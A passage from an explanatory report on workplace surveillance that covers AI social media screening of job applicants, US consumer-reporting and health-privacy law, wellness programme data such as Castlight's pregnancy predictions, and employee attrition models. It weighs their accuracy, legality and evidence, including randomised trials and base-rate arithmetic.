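3. Classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples, sort the text and images into risk categories such as threats, harassment, prejudice, sexual content, drugs or weapons.
4. The employer gets a report with the flagged posts and their labels. Some employers have a person check the flags first, or limit the report to categories that matter for the job.
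5. If the employer pays for monitoring after hiring, the software repeats the search at intervals and reports anything new.

In principle, an outside screener has an advantage over a manager who looks people up on Google, because it can leave out a person's religion, pregnancy or illness, which the manager would be bound to notice. Employers also have sensible reasons to want some of what a screener finds. A school about to hire a teacher would want to know whether the candidate had publicly threatened violence against children.

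The reports can be much cruder than that. In January 2020 an American worker wrote on Twitter about a check that Fama had run for an employer. According to the worker, the report was more than 300 pages long and listed every tweet they had ever liked that contained a particular swear word. In 2018 a start-up called Predictim sold parents risk ratings of babysitters based on their social media posts. The Washington Post described a 24-year-old sitter whom the software rated very low risk for drug abuse but slightly higher for bullying and disrespect, without showing which posts had led to the ratings. Facebook and Twitter then restricted the company's access to their data.

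### Where errors enter

A search can pick the wrong person in step 1. Criminal records usually include a date of birth, but a social media account may have a nickname, an old photo and no surname. Rhea, Markey, D'Arinzo and colleagues (2022) found this problem in an audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict a candidate's personality from a CV or an online profile. Humantic AI persistently linked people to data from other sources, and the links were often wrong. The audit also found that Crystal often gave the same CV different personality scores as a PDF and as plain text.

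In step 3, classifiers can misread what they collect. Irony is hard to detect because the writer means the opposite of the words, and the clue may lie in an earlier post or a shared joke. Röttger, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that hate speech detectors, including two commercial ones, often flagged posts that quoted abuse to condemn it. Classifiers can also show racial bias when they process dialect. Sap, Card, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) trained models on widely used collections of labelled tweets, and the models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The people who labelled the training data had shown the same bias. Newer language models handle context much better, but they still need to be given it, and a screenshot of one post may not contain it.

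Even a very accurate classifier can produce a misleading report because people post so much. Suppose someone has written 5,000 posts, of which five are real threats or abuse. If the software finds all five and correctly clears 99% of the rest, it will still flag about 50 harmless posts, so only one flag in eleven is right. For someone who has never written anything threatening or abusive, every flag is wrong. A careful human reviewer could remove the mistakes, but a recruiter with many reports to read may only notice that one candidate has 50 flags and another has three.

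Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how accurately Fama, Ferretly or similar services match accounts to people or label posts. The studies above tested other systems, so they can show which errors are likely but not how often these companies make them. Applicants who never see their reports can't point out errors in them.

### Do profiles predict performance?

Accurate labels would help an employer only if a person's posts help predict how they will work. In *Social Media for Selection?* (2016), Van Iddekinge, Lanivich, Roth and colleagues tested this with human judges rather than AI. They saved the Facebook profiles of 416 American students who were applying for full-time jobs and had 86 recruiters rate them. They later asked the students' supervisors how the students were doing at work.

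The recruiters' ratings correlated at between −0.13 and −0.04 with supervisors' ratings of performance, so people with higher-rated profiles did, if anything, very slightly worse. The ratings also failed to predict who left (between −0.01 and 0.01) or who intended to leave, and they added nothing to tests of cognitive ability and personality. Recruiters tended to give higher ratings to women and to white applicants, so an employer that relied on the ratings would have introduced bias without getting better staff.

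The recruiters had no training and no common method, which could have made their ratings less accurate. Zhang, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2020) gave raters more structure, including training, but their ratings predicted performance no better. That test included only 81 people, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The same team examined 266 job seekers' Facebook pages and found that many revealed age, ethnicity or religion, which American employers are generally not allowed to consider.

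Neither study tested the main product that screening companies sell today, warnings about rare and serious behaviour. Even if a recruiter's overall impression of a profile is worthless, a public threat against a former colleague could still be a useful warning. To find out, researchers would have to follow flagged and unflagged employees over time and compare what share of each group went on to harass or threaten someone. Until a vendor or researcher does that, the usefulness of these warnings is plausible but unproven.

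### What employers do with a candidate's religion

Acquisti and Fong (2020), in *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, studied what happens when employers find information they are not supposed to use. They created social media profiles for invented job applicants and sent applications to more than 4,000 American employers. The applications did not mention religion or sexual orientation, so an employer could learn that a candidate was Muslim or Christian, or gay or straight, only by looking them up online.

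The gay and straight candidates received callbacks at the same rate. The Muslim candidate's callback rate was 13% lower than the Christian candidate's. Nationally, this gap was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. But it was significantly larger in areas with more Republican voters, where employers were much less likely to call the Muslim candidate than the Christian candidate.

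The average probably understates the effect among employers that saw the profiles. The researchers estimated that only between a tenth and a third of employers had searched for the candidates, and the rest could not have discriminated on the basis of a profile. If a third of them looked and the national gap is real, the gap among those who looked would be about 40%. Employers report far more searching than the researchers estimated. In a 2018 survey for the job site CareerBuilder, 70% said they researched candidates on social media, and 47% said they were less likely to interview someone they couldn't find online. The survey covered general habits, while the experiment measured searches before the first callback, so both could be right.

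A screening company that removed religion from its reports would have prevented this discrimination, as long as nobody at the employer ran their own search. The experiment is therefore a stronger argument against informal searches by managers than against commercial screening.

### When a screening report is a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a US law from 1970, treats screening social media very differently from screening private messages. Its rules cover consumer reports used to decide whether to hire, promote, reassign or keep someone. A report can concern a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or "mode of living", which covers most of what people post. A company that regularly gathers or evaluates such information to sell reports is a consumer reporting agency. In 2011 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff considered Social Intelligence, an early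 seller of social media checks, to be one. Fama and Ferretly both advertise that they comply with the FCRA.

The FCRA does not apply when a manager looks up an applicant personally, because that creates no consumer report. It also excludes some reports to employers about suspected misconduct at work, so a company that hired investigators to look into an employee's posts might avoid the law's main duties.

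If the law applies, the worker has rights at each stage:

- Before ordering the report, the employer must tell the person in writing and get their permission.
- Before rejecting or dismissing someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. After the decision it must send a further notice.
- The person can ask the screening company for their file, including the names of employers that have used a report on them in the past two years.
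- They can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. The company must investigate, and correct or delete what it can't verify.
- The screening company must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible.

These rights are most useful at step 1 of the screening process, because someone who receives a copy can show that the account belongs to somebody else. They are less useful at step 3, where the post is real and the dispute is about whether a joke amounts to "harassment". The employer can also stand by its decision after a correction. But the FCRA gives workers a private right of action, so they can sue without waiting for a public agency. If a company broke the law wilfully, each worker can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a financial loss, which adds up quickly in a class action.

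### The circular that lasted half a year

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for the FCRA, tried to apply these rules to newer products in a 2024 circular on how the law should be enforced, *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions*. The circular said that reports scoring a current worker's productivity or risk could also be consumer reports. For example, the developer of an app that scores people's driving could be a consumer reporting agency if it used data from other sources, such as its other customers, to produce or train the score. By the same reasoning, monitoring software that only counts the keystrokes of an employer's own staff would probably fall outside the law.

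The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, under the Trump administration. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2025), the bureau withdrew 67 documents that day. It gave general reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025): it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement to what the law strictly required, and it did not think that anyone needed to rely on the old documents. The notice does not identify any error in the circular's reading of the FCRA. The bureau also withdrew a 2021 opinion saying that companies should not match records to people by name alone.

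None of this changed the law, and the circular was never binding. Workers can still sue, and their lawyers can still make the circular's arguments in court, but the regulator is no longer prepared to make those arguments for them.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are making similar arguments in a lawsuit they filed against Eightfold AI in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Companies including Microsoft and PayPal use Eightfold's hiring software. One of the applicants' lawyers, Seth Frotman, co-authored the 2026 test of nine monitoring apps and was the CFPB's general counsel when it issued the circular.

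The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Sagafi, Aaronson, McNerney and colleagues, 2026) alleges that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", and that employers typically look only at those with high scores. It also alleges that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and internet activity that applicants never supplied, and does not let them see or correct the result. Eightfold denies a central part of this, saying it does "not scrape social media and the like" (quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*). The complaint cites Eightfold's marketing, which refers to public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub and to profiles of more than a billion people. The denial and the marketing could both be true if the company uses career sites but not personal accounts.

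Eightfold also says that the law doesn't apply to it. It argues that it is a software company that neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports, according to the legal news service MLex in *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). An earlier summary, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), adds that employers use the software internally to analyse what applicants themselves provide.

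Eightfold can cite a 2019 ruling by the federal appeal court for California and other western states. The court held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae did not become a consumer reporting agency by licensing software that lenders used to assess loans. The withdrawn circular argued that the ruling depended on Fannie Mae's special position and on its purpose, which was to find out which loans it could buy, not to supply reports about people. The judge may well find that distinction convincing, but the plaintiffs will also need to show that outside data went into their scores.

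Eightfold moved the case to federal court, and Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) described it in April as still at the pleading stage. Eightfold filed its last known brief in July, and the judge does not appear to have ruled. If the claims survive, the plaintiffs can demand documents that show what the software collects, which would be better evidence in the dispute over social media than either side's public claims.

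Since the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Spokeo v. Robins*, a case about a website profile that allegedly got nearly every fact about a man wrong, people have had to show concrete harm to bring a Fair Credit Reporting Act claim in federal court. Littler, an employers' law firm, notes that more of these claims therefore now start or stay in state courts, although California's appeal courts disagree about whether a similar rule applies there.

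### Passwords and off-duty conduct

State laws fill some of the gaps the FCRA leaves, such as access to private accounts. In 2010 Maryland's prison service asked Robert Collins, an officer returning from leave, for his Facebook password during an interview. In 2012 Maryland became the first state to ban such requests, and more than half of the states now have similar laws. Many of these laws also forbid employers to make someone log in while a manager watches or to insist on being added as a friend.

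These laws would not have helped the Italian toll collector, because nobody asked for her password. New York's version, in force since March 2024, lets employers view messages and photos that a colleague or other contact with access to the account voluntarily shares to report or help investigate misconduct. Federal law gives no more protection. In *Ehling v. Monmouth-Ocean Hospital* (2013), a nurse had limited her Facebook posts to friends, but one of them, a colleague, sent screenshots to a manager without being asked. The hospital temporarily suspended her over one post. A federal court in New Jersey agreed that the law on stored electronic messages protected friends-only posts, but she lost because the colleague was allowed to see them and had shared them voluntarily. The Garante reached the opposite result in the Italian case, on very similar facts.

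The password laws do not cover public posts, and most explicitly exclude them. An employee dismissed over a public post must therefore rely on off-duty conduct laws, which only some states have and which vary a lot. New York protects political activities, such as campaigning for a candidate, and legal recreation, such as sports and hobbies, but an angry comment online may not count as either. Colorado's law is broader and covers any lawful activity outside working hours, but it applies only to dismissals, so an employer can still reject an applicant over a post.

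Colorado also makes an exception for restrictions that relate to a genuine requirement of the job. In *Marsh v. Delta Air Lines* (1997), Delta had dismissed a baggage handler for writing a letter to the Denver Post that criticised the company. The federal court accepted that he had written it in his own time, but held that loyalty to the company in public statements was such a requirement. Connecticut gives employees more room for criticism, because its law extends free speech rights to employees of private companies unless what they say substantially interferes with their work or working relationships.

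Federal labour law protects employees who discuss pay or working conditions together, online or offline, with or without a union. Posts about felled trees would be very unlikely to qualify for this protection, so in most states a company could dismiss a toll collector for them if they were public. It could also search for such posts itself rather than wait for a colleague to report them.

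## Health data from workplace wellness programmes

Some workers give their employers private information themselves, in return for cheaper health insurance. Wellness programmes encourage employees to exercise, have health checks or give up smoking, often by offering a discount or imposing a penalty. These programmes give American employers unusual influence, since most working-age Americans get their health insurance through a job.

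### West Virginia's points scheme

West Virginia's Public Employees Insurance Agency (PEIA) insures teachers and other public workers. In 2018 it planned to add Go365, an app from the insurer Humana, to its existing wellness scheme. PEIA's *Plan Year 2019*, a presentation for benefits staff, gave policyholders two ways to avoid a penalty. They could earn 3,000 points on Go365 by 15 May 2019. Alternatively, they could have their blood pressure, glucose and cholesterol tested, and either fall within set limits or get a doctor to sign a waiver.

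Anyone who did neither would pay an extra $500 towards treatment before the insurance started to contribute. The teachers' union, AFT-WV, also warned in *PEIA Go 365 Information & Plan Year Changes* of an extra $25 a month on the premium. Together the penalties could cost up to $800 a year, when West Virginia's teachers earned $44,700 on average.

| Activity | Points |
|---|---|
| Blood and weight screening, whatever the results | 2,000 |
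| Screening results within the limits | up to 2,000 |
| Health questionnaire, first time | 1,000 |
| Nicotine test | up to 800 |
| Every 1,000 steps on a connected device | 1 |

These figures, partly from PEIA's *Benefit Coordinator Quarterly Workshop* (2018), show that the scheme rewarded information much more than exercise. Someone with poor results could reach exactly 3,000 points by having the screening and filling in the questionnaire. Walking 10,000 steps in a day earned 10 points, before bonuses.

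PEIA had serious reasons for the scheme. West Virginia had the highest rate of adult obesity in the country and the largest share of smokers. The agency had learned from earlier screenings that many members didn't know their blood pressure or cholesterol, and it wanted doctors to find diabetes before patients needed insulin. Go365 gave members who couldn't meet the limits another option.

Many teachers saw Go365 as a punishment. One told the magazine Scalawag that the app was "the last straw" (*Learning from the leadership of West Virginia's striking teachers*, 2018). On 29 January 2018 Governor Jim Justice asked PEIA to make Go365 voluntary and drop the $25 charge (Office of Gov. Jim Justice, *Gov. Justice recommends changes to PEIA's Go365*, 2018). Teachers in three counties walked out four days later, and a statewide strike began on 22 February.

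About 33,000 people took part in the strike, which closed schools for nine days. According to the e-WV encyclopedia entry *2018 Teachers' Strike*, the strike ended with a 5% raise for all state workers, a freeze on changes to their insurance and a task force on PEIA's finances. Pay and the cost of insurance were the main issues. Go365 added to the anger, but the governor had withdrawn the penalties tied to the app before the strike began.

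PEIA ended its contract with Humana on 30 April. It said that the tax authorities now treated the app's rewards, such as gift cards, as taxable income, and that a voluntary programme without rewards would not be worth the money (PEIA, 2018). The $500 penalty for missing the blood test limits stayed in place. PEIA's board dropped the rest of the scheme in December 2018, with effect from the following July (West Virginia University's *PEIA Finance Board adopts Plan Year 2020 Plan*, 2019).

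### Where the data goes and when HIPAA covers it

AFT-WV told its members that their data would go to Humana, not to PEIA. Most programmes put at least one company between workers and their employer, and data can pass through four steps:

1. Workers fill in a questionnaire, have a screening or wear a device. Their doctors and pharmacies separately send claims to the insurance plan.
2. A wellness company stores the data, awards points and recommends activities. Go365 also calculated a "Go365 Age", which told people whether their body was older or younger than their years.
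3. An analytics firm, or the wellness company itself, combines the data and sorts people into categories, such as those at risk of diabetes.
4. The employer receives a report with the number of people in each category.

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds health plans, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle data for them, but not employers in their role as employers. Whether HIPAA protects the data from a wellness programme therefore depends on whether the programme is part of a health plan, according to the federal health department's guidance, *HIPAA Privacy and Security and Workplace Wellness Programs*.

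| Data | Programme within the health plan | Programme run directly by the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers and screening results | Covered | Not covered |
| Readings from a wearable | Covered once the plan or its contractor holds them, but usually not in the device maker's own records | Not covered |
| Insurance claims | Covered | Covered, because they belong to the plan |
| Categories assigned by an analytics firm | Covered if the firm works for the plan | Not covered if they rest only on the employer's own data |
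| Grouped report | The plan may give the employer summaries for limited purposes | No limit under HIPAA |

Some employers need to see individual records to help run their health plan. They must first promise to keep the staff who do this work separate from other employees, and not to use the records for decisions about people's jobs. An employer that doesn't help run the plan can normally see only who is enrolled or taking part, and summary data for changing the plan or seeking bids from insurers.

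AFT-WV also told teachers that HIPAA would stop Humana from sharing their data with other companies. This overstated the protection, because a health plan may share data with its contractors. Workers also cannot sue under HIPAA if someone misuses their records, so they must complain to the government instead.

### Pregnancy in the insurance claims

Workers can decline to fill in a questionnaire, but they can hardly use their insurance without generating claims. In February 2016 the Wall Street Journal reported that Castlight Health, an analytics company, was using claims to identify women who were likely to become pregnant. Castlight's clients included Walmart and Time Warner, according to Fortune (2016).

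Castlight looked for women who had stopped filling birth-control prescriptions or had searched for fertility information in its app. It then considered each woman's age and the ages of any children (The Independent's *Employers can now use big data to find out if you're pregnant*). The company could send her advice about prenatal care. It used predictive models, but a simple rule without AI could produce a rough version of its list of women.

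A woman may stop filling a prescription because she has switched to an implant, had side effects or separated from her partner. Castlight's models could therefore misjudge an individual, and the reports included no figures on how often they did.

Castlight's product manager said that employers saw only how many people were in a category and could not look up names (CBS News' *The "big data" app that predicts employees' health*). Segal Benz, a consultancy that advises employers on benefits, argued that press coverage had frightened people about a practice that was illegal and didn't exist. Segal Benz was right that nobody had shown an employer learning a pregnant employee's name from Castlight, or acting on it.

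The data was not anonymous to Castlight. Constellation Research's *Castlight Action Applies Predictive Analytics to Benefits Programs* describes the models as working on anonymised data, but someone must be able to link a result to a particular woman to send her a message.

Castlight Health later advertised much more direct uses of claims. *Castlight Boosts Wellbeing Solution with Claims-Based Insights* says the company can learn of a high blood pressure diagnosis as soon as the day after a doctor's visit, then track whether the patient collects their medication. A patient who has forgotten a refill might be glad of a reminder, but the tracking also means that a company working for the employer's health plan knows whether an employee is collecting their prescriptions.

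### One person in a team of six

Leaving out names protects people only if the group is large enough. Suppose a report puts one member of a six-person team in the "pregnancy" category. A manager who knows that four of them are men and that one of the two women is 61 can identify the other woman, possibly before she has told her family. If the inference is wrong, the manager will believe something false about her.

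A minimum group size would prevent this report, but an employer could still work out the same result from reports on two larger groups. If one report shows three pregnancies in a department of 40, and another shows two among the 34 people outside the team, one person on the team must be pregnant. A count that rises from zero to one just after someone joins the department similarly identifies the newcomer. A careful analytics firm would therefore also refuse to report on overlapping groups and would round small numbers.

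A 2016 US regulation partly deals with this problem. It lets an employer receive data from a wellness programme only in a grouped form that is not reasonably likely to identify anyone, unless the employer needs more to administer a health plan (Winston & Strawn's *EEOC Issues Final Rules on Employer Wellness Programs*). A report on six people would probably break this rule, although the regulation sets no minimum group size. The regulation also bars employers from requiring workers to agree to the sale of their medical information in order to take part.

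### Two randomised trials

Employers often justify collecting this data by saying that wellness programmes improve health and reduce costs. Two large American trials have tested both claims.

Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif ran the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study at the University of Illinois and published the main results in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019). They randomly chose 3,300 of the 4,834 participating employees and offered them a programme with a health screening, a questionnaire and activities such as stress management classes. The other 1,534 were the control group. The programme increased the number of people who had health screenings, but after more than two years the researchers found no significant effect on medical spending, other health behaviours, productivity or how healthy people said they were.

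In *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019), Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker tested a programme at BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores. They randomised worksites instead of individuals, so that colleagues who talked to each other would be in the same group. Twenty sites with about 4,000 employees got the programme, and 140 sites with about 29,000 did not. Dietitians taught modules on topics such as nutrition and exercise. About 35% of employees at the 20 sites completed at least one module.

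After 18 months, 69.8% of employees surveyed at sites with a wellness programme said they exercised regularly, against 61.9% at sites without one. They were also more likely to say they were managing their weight. But Song and Baicker found no significant difference in clinical measures such as blood pressure and cholesterol, or in medical spending, absence or job performance. A three-year follow-up in 2021 had similar results.

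The changes in behaviour that staff reported at BJ's count in favour of such programmes, although people who have just taken a course on exercise may overstate how much they exercise. Better habits can also take longer than three years to prevent a heart attack. An employer that wants to help its staff may reasonably pay for classes on that basis, but it can't promise quick savings.

### How selection creates false savings

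Many earlier studies had found savings, mostly by comparing employees who joined a programme with those who didn't, but those groups differ from the start. In Illinois, participants had lower medical spending and healthier habits in the year before the programme began.

Suppose 500 of a company's 1,000 employees join a wellness programme. In the year before, medical care cost $5,000 for each joiner and $6,000 for each of the others. If the programme changes nothing, the same gap will remain a year later, and by comparing the two groups a vendor can report that it saved $1,000 per participant, or $500,000 in total. A randomised trial avoids this error by comparing everyone who was offered the programme, including those who declined, with everyone who was not.

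When Jones and colleagues compared participants with non-participants, they found apparent benefits like those in the earlier literature. Most of these benefits disappeared when they analysed the same data using the random assignment. Their results were precise enough to rule out 84% of previous estimates of the effects on medical spending and absence.

A wellness programme could save an employer money by changing who works there, without improving anyone's health. If the programme attracts healthy people, or its penalties make it more expensive for unhealthy people to stay, the company's average medical costs will fall. Other employers or the public would then pay the medical costs of the people who leave.

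In *Employee Well-being Outcomes from Individual-level Mental Health Interventions* (2024), William Fleming of Oxford University compared participants and non-participants in programmes such as mindfulness classes and wellbeing apps, using a survey of 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations. Participants generally reported no better wellbeing than non-participants. Stressed people may be more likely to download a wellbeing app, so the comparison could hide a benefit. Even so, the study gives employers little reason to assume that collecting data on employees' moods will make them happier.

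### What counts as voluntary

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) generally forbids employers to give employees medical exams or ask about disabilities unless the job requires it. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) forbids them to request genetic information, which includes the illnesses of relatives, including a spouse. Both laws make an exception for voluntary wellness programmes without defining "voluntary".

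HIPAA has separate rules on insurance discounts that expressly allow rewards. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 permits a reward of up to 30% of the cost of coverage when an employee must meet a health target to earn it. The law treats a discount for taking part and a penalty for refusing as the same thing.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA and GINA, long held that a programme was not voluntary if employees had to disclose protected information to get a reward. In 2016 it reversed this position and allowed rewards or penalties of up to 30% of the cost of insuring one person. That cover cost about $6,700 on average in 2017, so an employer could charge employees who refused to disclose around $2,000 a year, well above West Virginia's $800.

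AARP, which represents older Americans, sued on behalf of its members. One member, whom the court called Declarant A, paid more for insurance because he would not disclose his medical conditions to his employer. AARP argued that people who couldn't afford the difference would have to disclose theirs. Business groups supported incentives, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce considered the EEOC's rules too restrictive in many ways. The incentives give people a reason to have a check-up they might otherwise put off.

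In August 2017, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for AARP in *AARP v. United States Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*. According to HR Daily Advisor, the EEOC had defended its 30% limit on incentives by arguing that it matched the HIPAA rules, was reasonable given insurance prices, and had the American Heart Association's support. Bates objected that none of this showed whether a worker facing a penalty of that size could freely say no. He did not decide what level would be acceptable, and AARP had conceded that some incentives were lawful.

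The Illinois trial randomised how much employees were paid for completing the screening and questionnaire. About 47% completed them for no payment, 59% for $100 and 63% for $200. About a quarter of those who took part for $200 would therefore not have done so unpaid. The trial can't show whether they felt coerced, since turning down a bonus is different from losing $2,000 for refusing.

The court cancelled the limit with effect from January 2019, and the EEOC removed it from its regulations (*Removal of ADA Appendix Sections*, 2024). In January 2021 the agency proposed to allow only token incentives, such as a water bottle, in many programmes, but suspended the proposal when the Biden administration took office (SHRM, *EEOC Proposes, Then Suspends, Regulations on Wellness Program Incentives*).

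Yale University charged some union employees $25 a week if they or their spouses refused tests such as mammograms, colonoscopies and diabetes screening. Federal rules allowed such fees when Yale introduced the programme (HR Dive). Employees sued over the programme in 2019, and also alleged that Yale had given a wellness company their spouses' insurance claims without permission (NAPA).

Yale settled for $1.29 million in a deal that a judge approved in November 2022. It also agreed to charge no fees for four years, a period now nearing its end, and to change how it passed on health data (AARP). The settlement averaged about $215 for each of the 6,000 workers before legal costs, although some received up to $1,300. Yale said it wanted to avoid expensive litigation. Because it settled, no court decided whether a fee of $1,300 a year makes a programme involuntary.

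### The rules in 2026

Employers still have no official figure for the largest incentive allowed under the ADA and GINA. The rest of the 2016 rules remain in force, including the one on grouped data (National Law Review). HIPAA also still limits incentives in programmes with health targets to 30% of the cost of coverage, or 50% for anti-smoking programmes. Programmes must offer anyone who misses a target another way to earn the full reward, such as a course on giving up smoking.

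Workers have filed more than 80 proposed class actions over insurance surcharges for smokers, according to Groom Law Group's *Clearing the Air*. Many concern refunds. If a smoker pays an extra $50 a month from January and finishes a stop-smoking course at the end of June, workers argue that the plan must refund the $300 already paid as well as end the surcharge. In the Department of Labor's *FAQs about Affordable Care Act and Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (August 2026), three federal departments said that they would not act against plans that end the surcharge without refunding earlier payments. Courts have disagreed on the point, and the workers' suits can continue.

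Official guidance on wearables lasted only briefly. In December 2024 the EEOC published *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws*. It warned that an employer that makes staff wear a watch recording their vital signs can't call this a voluntary health programme, and may be carrying out an unlawful medical examination. It also gave examples of how employers could break the law with the data:

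- They infer from heart rate, tiredness or temperature that a woman is pregnant, and dismiss her.
- They track an employee who takes a parent to a dialysis centre during a lunch break, and then ask about the visit in a way that reveals the family's medical history.
- They penalise workers with dark skin on the basis of a device that is less accurate for them.

The EEOC has since withdrawn the fact sheet, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) stresses that the underlying laws still apply, as they did after the CFPB withdrew its circular on screening reports. The fact sheet also mentioned smart glasses that detect emotions, which the EU's AI Act lets employers use only for medical or safety reasons.

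Many Americans want GLP-1 drugs, the expensive diabetes and weight-loss medicines that include Ozempic, so coverage of them is a much stronger incentive to join a wellness programme than a gift card. *Wellness Programs Under Scrutiny in EEOC's New Wearable Devices Guidance* (2025), from Groom Law Group, which advises employers, reports that health plans increasingly cover these drugs only for people who join such a programme. Participants may have to wear a fitness tracker and a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor on the skin that measures blood sugar day and night.

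A plan can reasonably check that a costly drug is working, and a doctor might want the same readings. But the sensors also record sleep, meals and exercise at home, and a patient who refuses them could lose a drug worth thousands of dollars a year. Groom's lawyers suggest that employers consider whether the drug's value makes the programme involuntary. If it does, an employer could argue that the requirement is an ordinary condition of insurance, not a wellness programme, and that the ADA's exception for genuine benefit plans applies. The 2016 rules barred wellness programmes from using that exception, so a dispute would probably depend on whether tracking a patient's steps counts as a wellness programme.

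## Predicting who will resign

Castlight used models to identify women who might soon be pregnant. Attrition models identify employees who might soon resign, and workers tend to keep both kinds of news private until they are ready to share it. The models give each employee a flight-risk score, an estimate of how likely they are to leave, usually within six or twelve months. Employers have a good reason to want these scores, since Brian Kropp of the advisory firm Gartner has put the cost of hiring a replacement at about half the person's salary.

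### HP's scores and IBM's 95%

In 2011 two analysts at Hewlett-Packard (HP), Gitali Halder and Anindya Dey, collected two years of data on employees' salaries, raises, job ratings and job rotations, along with whether each person had quit, and trained a model on it. Eric Siegel, a predictive modeling consultant, described their work in a 2013 book and in an article for an association of analysts, INFORMS's *Predictive Analytics* (2013).

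According to Siegel, the 40% of employees with the highest scores included 75% of those who would quit, almost twice the share expected from picking employees at random. But at a company with 330,000 staff, that group would contain 132,000 people. If a tenth of the workforce quit, fewer than one in five people in the group would leave.

HP's other results are harder to check. HP credited the scores with helping to reduce turnover in a team of about 300 people, from 20% in some regions to 15%. That is at most 15 people, and Siegel mentions no comparison team. HP's $300 million was an estimate of potential savings. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Siegel reproduces in *HP Piloted Program to Predict Which Workers Would Quit*, the estimate assumed that HP would introduce the system companywide, but HP had only "piloted" it. Siegel's own article says that HP scored its whole workforce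 but gave the scores to only a few senior managers. Halder told him that employees didn't know about the model and that HP had not designed it to penalise them.

In April 2019 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, told CNBC that the company could predict with 95% accuracy which employees would leave in the next six months. She would not explain how, and IBM does not appear to have published the test behind the figure or said what it meant by accuracy. The definition matters because, if about 5% of staff leave in six months, a program that predicts that nobody will leave is also 95% accurate.

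IBM's *The business case for AI in HR* describes alerts to managers about staff who are more likely to leave, and a tool that recommends pay using data such as the cost of replacing someone. The company reported saving $107 million through AI in its personnel department in 2017, but that total also covers recruitment, chatbots and other uses. SHRM reports IBM's estimate that attrition fell by 50% because managers followed the pay tool's recommendations.

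Diane Gherson, then IBM's head of personnel, said in an interview reported by the NZ Herald that the model used thousands of factors, such as time in the job, recent promotions and how pay compared with that at other employers. IBM did not use email, outside social media or internal message boards for these predictions. Separately, it did analyse posts on its internal social networks to show managers which issues concerned their staff.

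Even an accurate model can go out of date. Lewis (2021), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, revisited IBM's claim after the pandemic had changed why people stay in or leave a job. A model trained on departures from 2018 had no examples of someone quitting because the office had reopened.

### How an attrition model is built

1. The employer chooses a past date and labels everyone who worked there at the time as a leaver or a stayer, depending on what they did over the following months. It should separate resignations from dismissals, or the model will also learn whom managers tend to fire.
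2. It gathers inputs as they stood on that date, such as pay, tenure and overtime. SHRM lists absences, time since the last promotion, changes in performance ratings, commute time and activity on LinkedIn as typical. Some datasets include marital status.
3. Software finds the combination of inputs that best separates the leavers from the stayers.
4. The employer tests the model on a later period that it did not learn from.
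5. The model scores current staff, and the employer decides how high a score has to be before it flags someone.

A simple method for step 3 is logistic regression. It gives each input a weight, adds the weights that apply to a person to get a sum *s*, and converts the sum into a probability:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the starting value is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Regular overtime adds 0.7, and three years without a promotion adds 0.4. Someone with both has a sum of −1.1 and a risk of 25%. Newer methods can find more complicated patterns, but they also learn from what past leavers had in common. Oracle's *How Voluntary Termination Is Predicted* explains that workers may get a higher risk if many colleagues in the same job and department have resigned.

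Several common inputs come from workers' lives outside work. Commute time depends on where someone lives, and a LinkedIn profile belongs to the worker. hiQ Labs, an American start-up, used only data from outside the employer. It copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers a product that identified which employees were most likely to be recruited by competitors. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop in 2017, arguing partly that people who update their profiles may not want their boss to notice. A federal appeal court provisionally sided with hiQ, largely because the profiles were public. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and a settlement in December 2022 barred hiQ from copying profiles. The case gave workers some protection, but only because LinkedIn had its own reasons to oppose hiQ.

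Companies other than the worker's employer could also buy such predictions. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) recommends its method to recruiters, who could save time by approaching people who are about to leave, and to job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed. A worker might welcome a recruiter's call but would probably be less happy if their manager saw the same prediction.

### 2,500 warnings for 700 resignations

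Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, of whom 1,000 will leave in the next year. Its model flags 70% of the leavers and 20% of the stayers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will leave | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Will stay | 1,800 | 7,200 | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,500 people the model flags, 700 leave, or 28%. Statisticians call this share the model's precision. Its recall is the share of all leavers that it flags, which is 70%. The precision is low because employees who stay far outnumber those who leave, just as harmless posts outnumber threats in social media screening.

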